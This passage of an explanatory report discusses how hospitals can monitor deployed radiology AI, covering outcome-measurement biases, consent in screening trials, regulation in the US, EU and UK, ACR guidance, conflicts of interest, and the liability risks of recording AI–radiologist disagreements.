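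Follow-up, however, can miss cancers that a biopsy would find, and this can favour the AI. Suppose ten women have cancers that grow too slowly to cause symptoms. If the AI flags them, biopsies confirm the cancers and they count as ten correct positives. If it doesn't, no cancer appears during follow-up and they count as ten correct negatives, so the AI scores perfectly either way.

Treatment can also make a correct alert look false. Suppose a detector correctly flags a small haemorrhage, doctors stop the patient's blood thinners, and the patient goes home well. If the hospital uses "got worse within a week" as its test for a haemorrhage, it will count the alert as false because the treatment worked. Such outcomes can help show whether patients fared better, if there is a fair comparison group, but they are a poor guide to whether the finding was there.

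Survival time after diagnosis can also be misleading. If a woman would die of breast cancer in 2035 whatever her treatment, and AI brings her diagnosis forward from 2030 to 2028, her survival after diagnosis rises from five years to seven even though she lives no longer. Comparing deaths among all the women screened avoids this error, but it takes many more women and years.

The choice of which scans the AI processes can distort all of these comparisons. If a hospital uses its haemorrhage detector only at night, when patients tend to be sicker, deaths may be more common among patients whose scans the AI processed. PRAIM shows that radiologists can create a similar bias when they choose whether to use AI for each mammogram. A hospital can adjust for differences it has recorded, such as age and time of arrival, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looked ill.

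Randomising is the best remedy, and MASAI shows that a PACS can do it automatically. Where that isn't possible, a hospital group could introduce the AI at different sites in random order and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting. Either design would measure the combined effect of the AI and the people using it. To learn whether the AI itself was right, the hospital would still need to compare the AI's individual outputs with later tests.

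### Privacy, consent and starting with the report

To link AI results to outcomes, somebody has to know which patient each record belongs to, at least for a while. In the Norwegian study, random study numbers connected the AI results to screening records without patients' names. A hospital could limit the data further by sending a registry only patient identifiers and scan dates, and asking only for any cancer diagnosis and its date. But if the hospital destroys the key that connects study numbers to patients after the first year, it can't add interval cancers later.

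None of these large projects asked each woman for written consent. In MASAI, women learned about the trial from their invitation letters and could opt out, which 172 of 106,106 did. In PRAIM, the screening sites informed women about the AI, and an ethics committee waived the consent requirement. The Norwegian researchers relied on national cancer registry regulations and had ethics committee approval. Such arrangements keep nearly everyone in the data, which matters because people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. They also depend on national law, so hospitals in other countries may not be able to use them.

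Benjamin and colleagues considered connecting their proposed monitoring system to the electronic health record, which may contain the final diagnosis. They chose to begin with the radiology report and images because of the risks of receiving a comprehensive, unfiltered stream of patient data. They thought these would be enough for a first step, and that a system could add other types of data as each proved useful.

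That order suits fault detection because outcomes might take weeks to arrive and cover only some of the patients. The case for adding pathology from the start is stronger in breast screening, because the service already collects it for its radiologists and can use the same results to check the AI.

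## Who is responsible for monitoring, and what do the rules require?

Ten of the 16 radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) were not monitoring any AI, mainly because many of their projects were still in early testing. The interviews took place between April and June 2024, with six radiologists in the US and ten in Europe.

The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and it probably overstates how much monitoring ordinary departments do. The team approached 36 radiologists with known experience of AI or an interest in it, and 17 did not reply. An older survey from 2022, which Chow and colleagues cite, found that 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

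The most common method interview participants described was comparing AI outputs with radiology reports by hand, usually while evaluating a product before full use. In one department, radiologists added a set code to each chest X-ray report, which made the comparison easier. Only one participant described using language software to read the reports. Others had colleagues save interesting errors in a PACS folder or scan a QR code that opened a feedback form.

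The main obstacle was lack of time. One participant had done the work unpaid, without getting the hours recognised. Another pointed out that radiologists tend to press the feedback button when the AI is wrong but not when it is right. There was also no agreed definition of an "AI adverse event", so staff didn't know what to report or to whom.

Vendors varied in how much they helped with monitoring. One participant's vendor had neither suggested a way to monitor its product nor set up a channel for feedback. Most participants thought vendors and hospitals should share the responsibility, and several thought hospitals should take more of it because they have the duty of care to the patient. Two thought vendors should compensate hospitals for performance data, perhaps with a discount. That seems fair, but a discount would also give hospitals a reason not to report results that make the vendor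 look bad.

Chow worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the participants professionally. This could have made some of them less critical of vendors, though others still criticized them.

### What the law requires

Most of the binding duties fall on manufacturers. None of the laws in this table lists agreement with routine reports as a monitoring method, so the last column is a judgement about how a hospital or vendor could use it.

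| Rules | Who has duties | Position in late 2026 | Could agreement with reports count as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US device reporting rules** | Manufacturers and hospitals | Binding | Only indirectly, by revealing a case that someone has to report |
| **FDA lifecycle guidance** | Manufacturers | Draft | Possibly, as supporting data |
| **EU Medical Device Regulation** | Mainly manufacturers | Binding | Yes, as part of the data on performance |
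| **EU AI Act, high-risk rules** | Manufacturers and hospitals | Not yet in application for medical devices | Yes, especially if the product's instructions call for it |
| **Great Britain's surveillance rules** | Manufacturers | Binding since June 2025 | Yes, as part of the data on performance |
| **ACR practice parameter** | Radiology practices | Voluntary | Yes, since it leaves the method open |

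In the US, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have contributed to, and tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. Neither rule requires a hospital to measure how often its AI is right. If a haemorrhage detector's agreement with the radiology reports falls from 92% to 80%, the hospital doesn't have to tell the FDA, though it may have to report a death that a missed haemorrhage contributed to. Stricter rules are possible, since US mammography facilities already have to compare their radiologists' positive readings with pathology results.

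Anti-discrimination law also applies. Chow and colleagues point to Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, sex, age or disability, among other things. Comparing AI outputs with reports within each group could reveal a problem. But one of their participants found that scan records capture demographic details poorly, so a hospital may need to get them elsewhere.

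The FDA's guidance on deployed AI is less settled. In January 2025 the agency published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring after deployment, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even when final, the guidance will not bind manufacturers as a regulation does.

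The FDA has finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer modify its software in ways the agency has approved in advance, without a new application. Hospitals may get improvements faster, but they need the vendor to tell them about updates because they can't rely on a new clearance to alert them.

Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on topics including monitoring these products after release. The paper received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a product's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Software that drafts a report for a radiologist to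 sign would presumably count as less independent than software that issues the report itself, although the difference shrinks if the radiologist only skims the draft.

The FDA is also paying for research on methods. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a contract to test, using 1 million examinations, whether several LLMs together can evaluate AI-written radiology reports. The contract suggests that the FDA takes such evidence seriously, but does not show that the agency accepts it yet.

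In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime. A manufacturer would need access to a hospital's radiology reports to check whether its AI agrees with them, and two participants in Chow and colleagues' study described data-sharing approval as a serious obstacle. Hospitals that build their own software under the regulation's exemption for in-house devices must themselves review their experience of using it on patients and correct any problems.

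The EU AI Act goes further by giving duties to the users of high-risk AI, a category that includes most imaging AI. A hospital will have to monitor the software according to its instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it appears to pose a risk. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest.

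How much monitoring a hospital must do will depend heavily on the vendor's instructions for use. If the vendor recommends a monthly comparison with reports, a hospital that never makes one will find it hard to argue that it monitored the software properly. If the only instruction is to "monitor performance", almost any monitoring might be enough. The Act also requires hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but linking AI outputs to interval cancers requires keeping them far longer.

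Great Britain's newer rules require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and normally report serious incidents within 15 days. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts radiology reports as a reference for audits, but it offers only professional guidance. Its register of AI products in UK hospitals is also voluntary and held no performance data when Chow and colleagues wrote.

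### What the American College of Radiology asks for

At its 2026 annual meeting, the American College of Radiology approved the first practice parameter for imaging AI, which it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. A practice parameter is a professional society's statement of how to do something well. This one recommends that each practice set up a governance group, keep an inventory of its AI products and their versions, and test each product on local data against criteria agreed beforehand. The practice should then have a "monitoring mechanism" and use performance reports to check that its AI works as expected.

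The monitoring clauses don't specify what to measure, how often or on how many scans. A practice that compares the AI's results with radiology reports for 20 scans a year and one that does so for every scan could both claim to follow them. The ACR's announcement mentions defining "stop rules", but the monitoring clauses contain none, so a practice has to write its own. For example, it could suspend a haemorrhage detector if its apparent sensitivity stays below 80% for four weeks and a review of the scans confirms the fall.

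The parameter advises against permanently storing AI outputs that a physician has not incorporated into the reporting workflow. This protects the patient's record but could hinder monitoring, which requires those outputs too. The obvious solution is to keep them in a separate quality database, and the parameter lists monitoring data among the documents a practice should hold.

The ACR also runs a recognition scheme called ARCH-AI, which began in 2024. Sites attest that they meet its criteria, which include having a way to monitor their AI and registering for the college's Assess-AI registry, according to ACR's *Site Attestation Information*. A site can register without sending data. Radiology Business reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI when only four systems were fully live in the registry. The others may have monitored their AI in some other way, but ARCH-AI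 recognition alone didn't prove it. The scheme has since spread abroad, starting with the University Hospital of Bern, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR names first international ARCH-AI site*.

Accreditation should be a stronger test. The American College of Radiology (ACR) announced an AI accreditation programme on 1 December 2026. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* describes the process as peer-reviewed, so somebody other than the site would judge the evidence. According to Imaging Technology News, the programme will assess governance, security, local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, and will cover some AI that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device. Nobody can know how demanding it will be about monitoring until the ten pilot sites have gone through it in 2027.

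### Who holds the data, and who wants good results?

| Party | What it usually holds | Who pays | Interest in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI vendor** | Details of the software, its versions and its thresholds | The vendor, for the surveillance the law requires | Good results help sales |
| **Platform company** | Outputs from several AI products | The hospital, through platform fees | It benefits if hospitals keep or add products |
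| **Hospital or practice** | Images, reports and patient records | The hospital, including staff time | It may want to justify its purchase, but is liable for the patient's care |
| **Professional body** | De-identified data from many sites | The sites, through registry fees | It benefits if more sites take part |

No party has both complete data and complete independence. The hospital has the radiology reports, which the vendor may never see, but it may not know when the vendor changed a threshold. They have to cooperate, which risks letting the vendor shape the evidence on its own product. Twelve US health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc in 2026 to produce evidence and governance lessons, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). Such a group could collect far more data than one hospital, but its results would be more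 convincing if the health systems fixed the analysis in advance and could publish without Aidoc's approval.

The ACR's practice parameter addresses this conflict inside the hospital. Under it, members of the governance group should be impartial, and a manufacturer would be excluded from discussions about deploying its own product. The "clinical champion" who requests a product should not be a member either. The ARCH-AI criteria, however, include having a clinical champion in the group. The term may refer to the sponsor of one product in the practice parameter and to a general leader for AI in ARCH-AI. A hospital can satisfy both documents by having its AI leader step aside whenever the group discusses a product the leader proposed.

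The ACR has its own interests in AI monitoring, since it wrote the practice parameter, charges for the registry, requires registration for ARCH-AI and will run the accreditation. It is a better judge of accuracy than a vendor because it doesn't depend on the success of any one AI product. But its advice that practices need a national registry deserves the same caution as a platform company's advice that they need a platform. AI developers are also potential users of the registry, since the ACR says they can get performance reports from it.

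For its own project, the FDA has chosen a different kind of organisation, the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won a contract to monitor AI devices in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes plans for an advisory group of hospitals, an analysis of 12 months of data and public dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months start after that, the first full results will arrive in spring 2028 at the earliest.

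### Central registries or local control

A central registry can compare hospitals that use the same product, which makes a bad update easier to recognise. It can also spare small hospitals from building their own system. The ACR's chief executive, Dana Smetherman, told Radiology Business that small and rural practices should have the same access to monitoring as large ones. In the UK, a participant in a study by Chow and colleagues wanted regional imaging networks to take on AI governance so that individual hospital trusts wouldn't be overstretched.

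Another participant in the same study worried that directives from above might not match what was useful locally. Local staff know when a scanner has been replaced or new trainees have started, and they can look at the images. A registry that receives only de-identified text and codes can show that agreement between the AI and radiologists has fallen, but it can't establish which was right.

The strongest reason for local control is that only the hospital can act. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, who urged hospitals to settle who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. Hospitals need people who can override the AI for one patient, suspend it for a whole department, and decide when it is safe to switch back on. A dashboard is of little use if everyone who sees a warning assumes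 that someone else will decide what to do.

It is therefore sensible to make comparisons centrally and investigate locally. Coombs and colleagues expect staff time to be concentrated at installation and around changes such as scanner upgrades or new software versions. That is plausible for a stable product, but a hospital with 20 products and frequent updates may nearly always have a change to check.

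### Can a private practice manage it?

In an interview in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), radiologist Nina Kottler described using LLMs to compare reports with AI outputs at scale. A radiologist then reviews a subset of both the agreements and the disagreements, and the practice extrapolates the findings to the rest. She acknowledged that the automatic comparison alone doesn't give a validated sensitivity or specificity.

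The method is sound because it doesn't rely on the disagreements alone. But Kottler is chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which belongs to Radiology Partners, one of the largest radiology groups in the US. The group has an interest in AI being manageable for private practices, and it has far more scans and technical staff than most of them do.

Suppose a practice with five radiologists reads 2,000 head CTs a year, and the AI and the reports disagree on 4% of them, or 80 scans. Reviewing those and 200 randomly chosen agreements, at five minutes a scan, would take about 23 hours a year. Even a small practice could find that time, though it would also have to connect the systems and test the LLM's labels.

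The small number of patients is a bigger problem. With 100 haemorrhages a year, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, even if every report were correct. The practice could detect a complete breakdown by itself, but it would need to pool its data with other practices to detect a moderate decline.

### Could recorded disagreements be used against radiologists?

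Suppose the AI flags a haemorrhage, the radiologist reports a normal scan, and the patient dies of the bleed. A lawyer for the family could use the AI output to argue that the radiologist ignored a warning. About a third of the teleradiologists surveyed about haemorrhage detection had similar worries. The ACR's parameter won't reassure them, since it places liability for the care on practices and their physicians. It also advises practices to consider whether radiologists should state in the report that they disagree with the AI output, and notes that some states may require them to report that output.

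A disagreement between the AI and the radiologist is, by itself, poor evidence of negligence. At Northwell, the specialists who reviewed disagreements usually sided with the radiologist. But a lawsuit usually starts with a patient who came to harm, so a jury is likely to see one of the minority of cases in which the AI was right.

A hospital that doesn't monitor still faces this risk, because a lawyer can compare the AI output with the signed report years later if the hospital's systems have kept both. Monitoring adds a list of cases where the two disagree and a reviewer's opinion of each. Many US states give peer review some protection from use in court, and the parameter suggests reviewing adverse events that may involve AI within existing peer-review programmes. The protection varies and generally doesn't cover the original scan and report, so a hospital should take legal advice before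 deciding where to keep the reviews.

Records can also help the defence. Coombs and colleagues argue that documenting tests, trends and corrective action shows that an organisation took reasonable care. That evidence helps the hospital more than the individual radiologist, whose interests may differ. To find people who need training or products that perform badly, the parameter allows practices to track how often each user overrides the AI, and a radiologist might reasonably ask who else will see those figures.

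A voluntary standard may still carry legal weight. The ACR states that its parameters do not set a legal standard of care, and cites a decision in which the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat an earlier ACR standard as a national rule. But it also cites a concurring opinion from an Arizona appeals court that found specialty societies' guidelines useful in determining the standard of care.

A hospital that collects disagreements between the AI and its radiologists but doesn't read them is probably at the greatest risk. If nobody opens the list for six months and it contains a missed clot, the hospital had the information it needed to call the patient back during that time. It would be safer to name a reviewer for every scan that the AI flagged and the radiologist called normal, and to set a deadline of a day or two for urgent findings.
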